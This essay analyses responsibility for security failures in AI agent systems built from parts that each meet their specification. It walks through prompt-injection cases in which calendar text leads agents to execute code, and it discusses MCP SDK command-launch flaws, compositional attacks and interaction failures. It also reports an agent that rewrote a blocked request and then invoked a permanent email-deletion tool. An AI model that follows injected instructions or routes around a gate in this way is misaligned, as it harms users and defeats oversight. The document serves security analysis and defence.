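# Locating fault when every component of an AI agent system behaves to specification

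## The parts of an agent system and what each is specified to do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over several steps. It can look things up, send messages and run programs. Most agents combine parts from several parties. One company trains the model, another writes the program around it, a volunteer may have written its calendar connection, and the user supplies the passwords. Sometimes such a system leaks data or lets an attacker in, yet each party can show that its own part behaved to specification, meaning that the part met its written or implied requirements. It is then unclear who is responsible for the harm and who should repair what.

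In a hypothetical case, an office manager named Dana has an assistant on a work laptop with two tools, one that reads Dana's calendar and one that runs programs on the laptop. Dana added the second tool to convert video files and, when the assistant asked for permission to run something, ticked the box that stops it from asking again. Later, Dana types, "Go through today's calendar and deal with whatever the entries ask for." One entry is an invitation from a stranger, with notes asking attendees to download a preparation program and run it before the meeting. The assistant downloads and runs the program, which gives the stranger control of the laptop.

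Everyone Dana complains to has a good answer, and every answer is true. The company that trained the model points out that Dana told the assistant to do what the entries asked. The assistant's author has a record of the permission Dana gave. The people who maintain the protocol between assistant and tools find that every message was well formed. The calendar connector returned the entry word for word, and the program runner ran a program, as each was designed to do. The calendar company accepts invitations from outsiders by design. The access token was genuine and was used only to read the calendar, which it covered. Dana's IT department had reviewed both tools and found nothing wrong with either.

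Security researchers call the stranger's method prompt injection. Someone puts text into material that a model will read, and the text causes the model to do what that person wants. The stranger gained remote code execution, which is the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine.

### Who makes each part, and what they promise

The model, which comes from a laboratory such as Anthropic or OpenAI, produces output but does not execute anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the relation between a model and the software around it as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and the format of their inputs, the model emits a structured request when it selects an operation, and other software carries out the request.

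Laboratories set out what they promise about the content of those requests in longer documents on behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have the lowest rank, "No Authority", and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the model should treat instructions in an email or a tool result as information and not as commands. The word "delegates" in the *Model Spec* leaves it unclear whether Dana's request gave such instructions authority, so it is arguable whether the hijacked model stayed within its specification.

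OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what the company's models do, and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. It is normal for a model to meet its specification only most of the time, whereas a file parser that did so would count as broken.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and asks the user for approval. Its maker is an application author, who builds a product from other parties' models, libraries and protocols, though the laboratories also write harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Many of a harness's written duties come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under the current version, set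 out in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the harness (MCP's "host") enforces security policy and consent, handles the user's authorisation decisions and controls what passes between tools.

The strength of the consent requirement varies between pages of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On the overview page, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the page gives such key words their defined force only when they are capitalized. The *Tools* (2026) page uses a capitalized but weaker word: there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a tool call. In the convention that MCP follows, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, so an author who lets users switch the prompts off, as Dana did, can claim to conform.

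The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies the format of messages, how a harness discovers and calls tools, and how access tokens are handled. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' announcement of the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard offers only principles on consent, privacy and tool safety, and states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Akamai, which sells security services, argued in SecurityWeek that the July revision reduces protocol-level enforcement further, because it leaves some decisions that the protocol used to enforce to server developers and platform operators.

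A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent through MCP. It may come from the company whose service it connects to, an open-source project or a third party. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that the risks differ with where the code originates, where it runs and what it can reach. On a user's own machine, the harness often starts the server as a local process and communicates with it over standard input and output (MCP's STDIO transport). The process has the same rights as the user's account unless somebody restricts it.

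MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. It is unclear how a server would sanitise a calendar entry, since a request to run a program is ordinary English and the server's job is to pass ordinary English along. MCP's designers also wanted servers to be extremely easy to build and unable to read the whole conversation. Restricting access to the conversation protects the user's privacy, but it also means that the program runner on Dana's laptop could not find out what Dana had asked for.

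The calendar server relies on an outside service, the calendar itself. Its operator promises to store entries and return them to any reader with a valid token, whether that reader is Dana or a model.

Tokens are the system's credentials. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require a client to name the server it wants a token for, and a server to check that each token it receives was meant for it. A thief therefore cannot take a token for one service and use it at another. However, Nik Kale, an engineer, notes in SC Media's *After the identity fix* that identity controls establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it.

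The deployer is the person or organisation that installs the agent, connects its tools and grants its permissions. Dana and the IT department share that role. Deployers seldom have a specification of their own, but they have duties under other parties' documents. Businesses and individuals who use Anthropic's models through its programming interface take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they accept its usage policies. Under MCP's principles, users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it. Dana understood what each tool did, but the danger came from having both at once, a case of what engineers call feature interaction.

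### One tool call, step by step

Dana's morning looks like this from the inside:

1. The harness asks each tool server for its list of tools. The reply gives every tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema for its inputs.
2. The harness packs the application's instructions, the tool list and Dana's message into one structured input and sends it to the model.
3. The model returns a request to call the calendar tool with today's date.
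4. The harness checks whether the call needs Dana's approval, then sends the calendar server the tool's name, the arguments and the token.
5. The server checks the token, queries the calendar service and returns the entries as text.
6. The harness appends that text to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
7. The model returns another request, this time to download a program and run it. The harness finds Dana's standing permission and passes the call to the program runner.
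8. The result goes back to the model, which returns a closing message for Dana, and the loop ends.

InfoQ (2026) described the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness adds each tool call and piece of reasoning to the prompt and runs the model again until the model signals that it has finished. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the user hears anything.

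The stranger's text enters at step 6, in the calendar entries. OpenAI's message format gives every message a role, and these entries have the role "tool", so the model has some information about whose words are whose. That information is lost at step 7. A call to a tool server consists of the tool's name, its arguments and required metadata (the protocol version, the client software's identity and the features it supports). No required field records whose words led to the call, so the program runner would have received the same message if Dana had wanted the program.

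So unless the harness's author has built something extra, only the model can separate Dana's wishes from the stranger's. CoSAI's paper treats this as the main reason older methods of analysing threats fit badly. Those methods assume that components follow predefined logic predictably, whereas MCP puts a language model at the centre of decisions that matter for security. The paper also lists "overreliance on the LLM" among the threats specific to MCP, where developers of tool servers write very permissive tools because they assume the model will call them correctly.

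### Three senses of "to specification"

Dana's suppliers all say that their parts worked, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. They can mean that a part matches its documentation, does what its maker intended, or does what its users may reasonably expect. Much of the argument over real incidents comes from people switching between these meanings without saying so.

A case much like Dana's occurred in a real product, Anthropic's Claude desktop application, which uses extensions as local tool servers. The security vendor LayerX described it in February 2026 in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. The researchers created a calendar event with a dull title and put instructions to download and build some code in its notes. They then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to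 an extension that can execute commands, and the code ran without a confirmation prompt. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic declined to act on it, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is a maker's statement of which attackers and attacks its product is meant to withstand.

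Anthropic replied that it had not set out to defend the product against this. LayerX objects that the product did not do what a user would expect, since a human assistant told to "take care of it" would sort out scheduling conflicts. Both can be right, because Anthropic is describing what it intended and LayerX is describing what users expect. LayerX also holds that calendar data should never flow to a program runner without the user's explicit and informed consent, given at least once. Under that rule, whether the flow is acceptable depends on what the user agreed to. A developer who keeps a maintenance schedule in a calendar may want exactly this chain of tools and may have agreed to it knowingly, but Dana agreed only to video conversion.

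The program runner on Dana's laptop ran the commands it received, as its manual specifies. Dana expected that a tool for converting videos would not run a stranger's program, which seems fair, but nothing in the manual guaranteed that. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because documentation describes a part by its inputs and outputs, while users form expectations about the whole product. OpenAI likewise explains that its Model Spec covers the model and not the entire product, which also includes memory, monitoring and other layers.

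Conversely, a model can fall short of OpenAI's Model Spec while behaving as its regular users have learned to expect, because OpenAI writes the spec as a target that its models may not yet meet. The company hopes that publishing this target will help people distinguish bugs from intended behavior, and it probably does for a model considered on its own.

### Hardy's confused deputy

The puzzle is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

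Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and save them in a file in SYSX. Ordinary users could not write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because of the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

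Hardy asks who is to blame and concludes that the code that writes debugging output to the file the user names "cannot be blamed". The code could refuse any file outside the user's directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file there, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another was added.

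Hardy insists that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Even so, adding the licence was not a mistake in the ordinary sense. The compiler needed it to write the statistics, and the operating system enforced it exactly as defined. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it is not clear what they should have done.

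Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It had the user's rights because the user ran it, and its licence gave it rights over SYSX. It needed the licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which it was relying on, and it confused the two. Tymshare's staff first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between them. Soon some applications needed more than two sources of authority, and other kinds of authority did not involve files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown until Hardy's written version needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

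Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output's destination instead of a name. The compiler would use these capabilities to write to each, with no names to look up and no separate permission check. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, so the attack could not begin. Hardy had an interest in this remedy as senior architect of Key Logic, whose operating system was built on capabilities, but the argument does not depend on the product.

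### The deputy in an agent

An agent that holds a user's tokens is in a similar position to the compiler. Dana's tokens and standing permission correspond to the home files licence. The calendar entry corresponds to the file name, because an outsider supplies it and the agent uses Dana's authority on it. MCP also separates names from authority, much as Tymshare's system did. When a server needs to refer to something across several calls, such as a shopping basket, it returns a text label. The guidance for servers that authenticate their callers is that such a label "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's rights on each call. In Dana's case that check would have passed, because Dana is entitled to run programs.

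The two cases differ in ways that affect the remedy. At Tymshare, the attacker ran the compiler and the extra authority belonged to the company. In Dana's case, the victim runs the agent, the authority is the victim's own, and the attacker has no account. The compiler also wrote its statistics and its debugging output from separate places in its code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model's requests all come out of one stream of text, so something outside the model would have to decide which authority goes with which request.

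Writers who apply Hardy's story to agents disagree about which component is the deputy. Quarkslab, a security firm that sells audits, says it is the tool. Its engineers built a mock medical assistant on a small model from 2024, with a tool that fetched a patient's history by number. Logged in as patient 1, they asked for another patient's history and got it. They then added an instruction limiting the model to the logged-in patient. This stopped the direct request, but the model still fetched patient 2's records when a web page contained hidden instructions to do so. The attack failed once they rewrote the tool to check the requested number against the login session. This is good evidence for repairing that tool, but the repair works because the session already identifies whose records the tool may open. Dana's program runner has no comparable fact to check.

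Kale treats the model as the deputy but also puts the check at the tool. The harness would sign a short digest of the user's request together with the operation the request calls for, and the tool would refuse any call that did not match. With a request as open as Dana's, it is hard to tell which operation the harness should sign. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* page uses Hardy's term, "confused deputy", more narrowly, for an attack on servers that stand between MCP clients and another company's service. In this attack, a malicious client obtains authorisation codes without the user's proper consent.

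Deciding where the fault lies matters in practice because the institutions that handle security flaws need a responsible party. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can repair it before publishing it, as LayerX did with Anthropic. A CVE record is a public entry, with an identifier, for one vulnerability in named products. Authorised organisations called CNAs assign the identifiers, and the CNA is often the vendor of the affected product. Microsoft, for example, assigned CVE-2026-21520 to a prompt injection in its own Copilot Studio. Both disclosure and CVE records depend on having a product to name and someone able to repair it, but in Dana's case eight parties could each decline responsibility in good faith.

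People assign fault in four ways in cases like this one. Some blame the maker of a component that many products share, such as the protocol or its software kits, because a weakness there affects everyone who builds on it. Others blame whoever connected the parts, because only that party could see that a calendar was being combined with a program runner. Others blame the model for acting on a stranger's words. And some, following Hardy, blame the way authority is arranged among the parts, rather than any of the parts themselves.

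## How correct parts combine into an insecure whole

The four answers differ on whom to blame but agree that a system can be insecure even when each of its parts meets its specification. Testing the parts separately, even carefully, can miss the problem. Telephone engineers and designers of computers for classified data ran into this long before anyone built an AI agent, and their cases are easier to check because the parts are simple.

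### Feature interaction in telephone networks

In telephony, a feature is a function added to basic calling, such as call waiting or call forwarding. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) dates features to the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. Different developers usually wrote the features and tested each one alone or with one particular service. Feature interaction occurred when several features running on the same call changed each other's behaviour. According to *Feature Interactions* (2014), the programme of a computer science seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, the problem became a crisis in telecommunications.

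*Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the field, includes the standard example, which involves three people, A, B and C. A does not want to call C, so A subscribes to a screening feature with C's number on its list. B subscribes to a feature that forwards calls to C whenever B's line is busy. A dials B while B's line is busy and ends up talking to C.

The screening feature is specified to block calls that its subscriber dials to a number on the list. A dialled B, who is not on the list, so the feature had no call to block. The forwarding feature is specified to send incoming calls to the chosen number when its subscriber's line is busy, and it did so. Both features met their specifications, but the result was not what A wanted.

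Researchers who use formal methods have a general test for this. Let F₁ and F₂ be two features, and φ₁ and φ₂ the properties that each should have. Suppose that each feature satisfies its own property (F₁ ⊨ φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ φ₂). The features interact if the two running together, F₁ ⊕ F₂, do not satisfy both properties at once, that is, if the following is false:

F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂

In A's case, the result depends on the wording of φ₁. The combination passes if φ₁ reads "block calls dialled to C", even though A is on the phone to C, but fails if it reads "no call from A ever reaches C". The test therefore catches only conflicts with wishes that somebody wrote down.

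The stricter wording still does not show which feature is at fault. The screening feature meets that wording on a network without forwarding, so its developer could have tested it thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Blocking the forwarded call would protect A but break B's feature. Somebody has to decide whose wish takes priority, and neither specification contains that decision.

The review describes three kinds of work on the problem. Filtering is a quick first pass that discards combinations unlikely to interact, so that engineers can spend their time on the rest. To detect interactions, some researchers model the features before release and search the model for conflicts. Others run a "feature manager" on the live network, a program that watches for events that more than one feature tries to handle. Resolving a conflict can mean giving one feature precedence, consulting a table that engineers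 drew up in advance, or letting the features negotiate. Many of the methods used on live networks ended the call. Calder and colleagues partly defend this on the grounds that a single call is cheap and a cleverer solution might confuse the callers.

None of this solved the problem. Most of the experiments covered only a few interactions, which the researchers already knew about. The main obstacle was the number of combinations. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs of tools and 19,600 triples, and one more tool adds 50 pairs and 1,225 triples. These figures count each combination once, but the same two tools can behave differently depending on their order and the data they receive. The same growth limited formal methods, many of which could examine only some of the possible behaviour.

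Deregulation made matters worse by letting independent companies offer services on the same network. They kept the details of their products private, so nobody had the information to check every combination before release. Calder and colleagues point out that standardising the form of messages does not prevent interactions, because engineers need a specification of what the messages mean, and this is hard to write. MCP, which standardises the form of a tool call, has the same limitation.

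The review ends by asking who is responsible when services from several companies interact badly. It lists the service providers, the vendors, the network operator and even the users as candidates, and predicts that social, commercial and perhaps legal forces will decide. On a slide in *Where Are My Constraints and What Do They Constrain?*, Thüm (2026) asks "whom to blame?" about a 2012 incident with a baby-monitor app that worked by placing a phone call. Thüm had tested the app carefully and used it for months. Then an automatic update to Skype made the phone ask whether to place calls through Skype, which made the monitor useless when nobody but the baby was there to answer.

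### Accidents in which nothing broke

In another of the review's examples, a thief hits the front of a parked car and all its doors unlock. The car's safety feature treats the blow as a crash and unlocks the doors so that passengers can get out and paramedics can get in. This defeats the security feature, which should keep the doors locked, although no part of the car has malfunctioned.

Safety engineers call accidents of this kind component interaction accidents. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes these accidents, in which the parts meet their requirements but affect each other in an unsafe way, from component failure accidents, in which something breaks. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors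 gave off brief false signals, which was normal and which engineers expected. The software's developers, however, took such a signal to mean that the craft had landed, and they had programmed the software to shut down the engines in response. The engines stopped too early and the lander fell to the surface. Investigators considered this the most probable cause, though they had to infer it because the craft sent no data during its descent.

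On Leveson's account, neither the legs nor the software failed, so more reliable versions of both would not have prevented the crash. The software's requirements were wrong, since they should have included ignoring the early signals, but one can see this mistake only by considering the legs and the software together.

### Noninterference and the hook-up problem

In computer security, the same fact can be stated mathematically. Some computers hold both secret and public data and serve people cleared for each. One possible aim for such a system, according to Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), is to prevent public ("low-level") users from determining which secret ("high-level") inputs have occurred.

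A system has noninterference if nothing secret users do affects what public users see. Suppose a machine shows public users the total of the numbers they enter and stores secret numbers elsewhere. Removing the secret inputs from any day's work would leave the public total unchanged, so the machine has noninterference. It would not have it if the total included the secret numbers.

Many systems can respond to the same input in more than one way. They need a looser version of noninterference, called generalized noninterference, which requires that whatever a public user sees could have occurred with any sequence of secret inputs. What the user sees may vary, but it never lets them rule out any secret activity.

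In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough studied whether such security properties survive when engineers connect systems. Generalized noninterference does not. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (1994) explains McCullough's counterexample in detail, and a simplified version follows.

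A relay accepts secret messages and passes each one on after a delay. A public user can send the relay a "cancel" command. If no secret message is waiting, the relay may send the user a notice that there is nothing to cancel, but it need not. The user cannot tell whether there were any secret messages, because any number may have passed through before a notice, and the relay may have left out a missing one. The relay therefore satisfies generalized noninterference.

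Two of these relays can form a loop in which each passes its secret messages to the other and the first forwards the "cancel" command to the second. A secret message that enters the loop never leaves it. If transfers take no time, one of the relays always holds the message, and that relay cannot send the notice. A public user who receives the notice from both relays therefore knows that no secret message has entered, so the pair leaks information even though each relay works as specified.

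McLean introduces probabilities to show how much. Suppose a relay with nothing waiting sends the notice half the time, and a circulating message is equally likely to be in either relay.

| Notices the public user receives | No secret message | Secret message in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| First relay only | 25% | 25% |
| Second relay only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

A hostile program on the secret side could use this difference to signal to a public user, by flooding the relays with messages or blocking them. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per use. The channel can appear when two relays are combined even if neither leaks on its own. A single relay that works so fast that messages never wait sends the notice half the time whatever the program does, so the notice gives the public user no information about the secret side.

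Feedback between components can make a system insecure even when each component is secure. McLean shows that generalized noninterference survives when one system only passes its output to the next. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and give a way to connect systems that preserves it even with feedback. An agent has feedback by design, since each tool's output goes back to the model, so it is the kind of system for which checking parts separately gives the least assurance. These results do not prove that agents leak, because nobody has shown that their parts satisfy noninterference.

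McLean explains that these properties require certain courses of events to remain possible. When two systems must fit together at every step, some of those courses become impossible. This can also happen within a single system. An engineer might build a relay that always sends the notice when nothing is waiting. The relay would conform to the design, which permits the notice, but a missing notice would now reveal that a secret message was waiting.

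Some more demanding properties do survive when systems are connected. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. Connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. McLean offers a simpler alternative, separability, under which any possible sequence of secret events can occur alongside any possible sequence of public events. Separability survives both chains and loops. Noninference does too, but McLean considers it too weak in general, since it requires only that a possible sequence of events remain possible with all the secret events removed.

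The drawback of separability is that public events cannot affect secret ones. A system with this property could not even send a log of public activity out on a secret channel. McLean notes that properties of this kind can also protect integrity, by preventing untrusted input from affecting what trusted users receive. An assistant built that way would have protected Dana from the stranger's invitation, because nothing in the calendar could have influenced its actions. For the same reason, it could not have done its task of dealing with the calendar entries.

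### Failures of agents without an attacker

Reviews of research on agent security reach a similar diagnosis. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) examines 85 papers and traces the insecurity of agents to "architectural coupling", meaning that weak isolation lets a vulnerability in one layer spread to others. About 66% of the papers dealt mainly with attacks on the model's inputs, and fewer than 5% with the actions that follow. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) likewise concludes that defences at single points "rarely compose". Both reviews are judgements about a body of research, but two studies from September 2026 tested combinations directly.

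One of them involved no attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that change their own harness as they gain experience, by saving memories, revising prompts, storing reusable procedures or adding tools. A developer might test each change before accepting it, but the team wanted to know whether changes that were safe separately could be unsafe together. In their example, a rule lets everyone in an authorised group use the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the list. Bob gets access to that account only if both updates are made.

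The agents ran on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. For each request, the team chose two updates to different components and ran the agent four times: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They included only cases where the original agent was safe and where each update alone kept it safe and able to do its job. They counted a failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates. They repeated this with three updates, running all eight combinations and counting only failures that needed all three. The tasks came from three existing sets of safety tests for agents.

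| Test set | Failures with two updates | Failures with three updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few eligible cases |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

A developer who had tested every update and every pair would still have missed the 18 failures in the last column. The same model can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single unsafe run might be chance. The team therefore checked the tool calls, their arguments and their effects, as well as the safety label, for evidence that the failure needed the combination.

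The percentages are little evidence of how often this happens in practice, which Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to measure. All the AgentDojo cases combined variants of one refund calculation task, 60 in total, with a small pool of updates, so the 22 failures are not independent. The Agent-SafetyBench figure is based on 11 cases. The team used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might fail less often or in other ways. The claim that each update was safe also covers only the request in question, so it is weaker than a claim that the update meets a specification in general. Someone who blames the model could add that it was the same in every run and may have made the combinations unsafe. The study does establish that approving each change separately is not enough to ensure that the combination is safe.

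Testing every combination soon becomes impractical here too. If each of three kinds of component holds n items, there are 3n² + n³ combinations across components, which comes to 132,500 when n is 50. One new item adds another 2,600. The team therefore compared ways of catching failures without testing everything in advance. Retesting the whole harness after updates reduced the 22 AgentDojo failures to 6. It missed some because a test reveals only the interactions it triggers. Checking every action while the agent ran left 1 failure but added about 104 seconds to each task. The team's own monitor records which groups of items might interact and checks an action only when all the items in a group are involved. It left 2 failures and added about 33 seconds per task. Telephone researchers had also expected to rely more on checks in the running network, as services from different companies began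 to interact there for the first time.

### Attacks made of ordinary steps

The other study, *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), deals with combinations that an attacker arranges, which it calls compositional attacks. In one example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to read a value from a local file and put it in a domain-name record. Both steps are routine, but the value is a credential and the attacker can read the record. The team's defence, also called AGATE, is a gate in the harness that checks who authorised an action and where its data came from.

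The team first tested attacks without the gate on two harnesses, DeepSeek Harness and OpenCode, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the material made the attack apparent, the agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24. When routine wording concealed the attack, they carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in 9. In most of the other runs, the agents did the legitimate work and removed or changed the harmful step. These results fit the idea that models have more trouble with attacks whose steps look ordinary. However, the two groups used different scenarios and scoring procedures, so the wording may not have caused the difference.

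The study also reports a collection of 153 attack records. These include single-step attacks and some that the agents refused, so 153 is not the number of successful compositional attacks. For part of the collection, the team tried 20 candidates and kept the 14 that worked on at least one harness. All the attacks assume either an outsider who plants text or a user who gives harmful instructions. The team did not vary the number of steps leading to the same harmful outcome, so the results do not show that splitting an attack into steps makes it more likely to succeed.

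Further tests with the model GLM-5.3 Flash applied the gate to simulated business tools. In one scenario, the gate blocked a request because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the request and called a simulated tool that permanently deletes email. In a separate deployment, on a harness called OpenClaw, the number of attacks that worked through reading rose from 3 to 8 after the agent's ability to execute commands was narrowed. These figures have no matched comparison, but they are a reason to check the whole system after restricting one part of it.

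The gate also interfered with harmless work, blocking at least one action in 6 of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios. Of the eight blocked actions, five were legitimate reuse of a file's contents and two were false matches on file names. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues explain that legitimate work can move data from source to destination in the same pattern as an attack. The gate can establish that text came from a particular file, but not whether the user wanted it copied.

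## The case for blaming the maker of a shared component

Nobody can test every combination of parts in advance, so it makes sense to look first at the parts that appear in thousands of combinations. One such part is a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code. MCP has official SDKs so that developers of harnesses and tool servers need not program the protocol themselves. If an SDK has an unsafe default, every product built on it inherits that default, and each developer has to notice and correct the problem separately. The SDK's maker could correct it once for everyone. People who argue this way often ask for software that is "secure by design", meaning that makers build in protection rather than leaving customers to add it.

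The dispute that made this argument prominent began in April 2026 with OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. The company's researchers traced flaws in many AI products to one design decision in Anthropic's official MCP SDKs, the way the STDIO transport starts a tool server. They repeatedly asked Anthropic to change it, and Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". OX Security sells tools that find this pattern in customers' code and advertises them in the same post, but engineers elsewhere who dispute its conclusions describe the mechanism in the same way.

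### How the SDK starts a local server

To start a tool server, an application gives the SDK the name of a program and a list of arguments. Normally a developer writes both into the application's code, for example to run a particular Python file. The SDK has the operating system start the program and then exchanges opening messages with it, called the handshake. If the program is a tool server, the application gets a working connection. If it is something else, such as a command that deletes files, the handshake fails and the application gets an error, but OX Security points out that the command has already run by then.

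The SDK cannot reverse these steps, because a program has to be running before it can answer. A check would have to examine the command before the launch, and the SDK has no such check.

Obsidian Security, another security vendor, explains in *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* that the STDIO transport is meant to do this. Many tools need to reach local files, code repositories or a command line, and starting them as local programs avoids opening a network port. As a result, anyone who can influence the configuration can run code on the machine. This is harmless when a developer sets the command in advance, but dangerous when the application takes it from a user or a stranger. ARMO, also a security vendor, adds that several ordinary project files have been able to run code on developers' machines in a similar way for years.

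The complaint is therefore mainly that the SDK treats both uses alike, rather than that it can start programs. A developer who passes a user's text into the command gets no warning. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own secure gateway for agents, all ten official SDKs behave this way, including those for Python, Java, Swift and Rust. Two popular libraries, LangChain's MCP adapter and FastMCP, pass the command to the SDK without checking it, so an application author may never see the SDK function that runs it.

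### Four routes to the launch

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the attacks into four families, according to how an outsider's command reaches the SDK.

The simplest route is a settings page. Many AI applications let users add a tool server by typing in a program and its arguments. LangFlow, a workflow builder owned by IBM, gives a session token to anyone who requests one, so an outsider could enter a command in place of a server and take over the machine. The researchers found 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet, although its makers designed it for local use. They reported the problem on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

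In the second family, the application does check the command, but the attacker gets past the check. Flowise and Upsonic, two more tools for building agents, both had this problem.

The third family uses prompt injection. Coding assistants keep their list of tool servers in a configuration file that they may be able to edit. In Windsurf, instructions hidden in a web page led the assistant to add an entry to that file, and the program in the entry then ran without further action by the user. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot required at least one approval from the user, so their makers did not count the behaviour as a vulnerability.

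The fourth family relies on an option that the settings page does not show. Letta AI, a platform for agents with memory, offered users only connections to remote servers, but its back end still accepted local ones. The researchers intercepted their own request, changed the connection type and ran a command on Letta's production servers. Letta was one of six live platforms where they ran commands, and some of those platforms required a login.

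The company's main post lists a different fourth family, in which attackers distribute malicious servers through registries, the online directories where people find tool servers. Nine of the 11 registries that the researchers tried accepted a test package. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, only GitHub's registry blocked it, which leaves one registry unexplained. The result is worrying, but it is weak evidence against the SDK. Anyone who installs a malicious server runs the harmful code in its package, even if the SDK has checked the command carefully.

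### Counts, estimates and CVE records

The company puts the scale of the problem at more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, up to 200,000 vulnerable instances and more than 150 million downloads. Only the first figure is a count of machines. According to flyingpenguin, the researchers found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. The 200,000 figure is an estimate, about 27 times as large.

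The download figure appears to be the sum of 73 million downloads for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a gateway that connects applications to many models) and 22 million for FastMCP, which total 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP use the SDK themselves, so one installation can count twice, and automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. The figure shows that the SDK is popular, but not how many people an attacker could reach.

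The CVE records are more informative, because each concerns a named product. The advisory lists these:

| Product | Identifier | Repair status in the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Latest version affected |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | All versions affected |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
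| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Version 4.3.1 affected |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | All versions affected |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | All versions affected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | All versions affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Versions above 3.1.0 affected |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | All versions affected |
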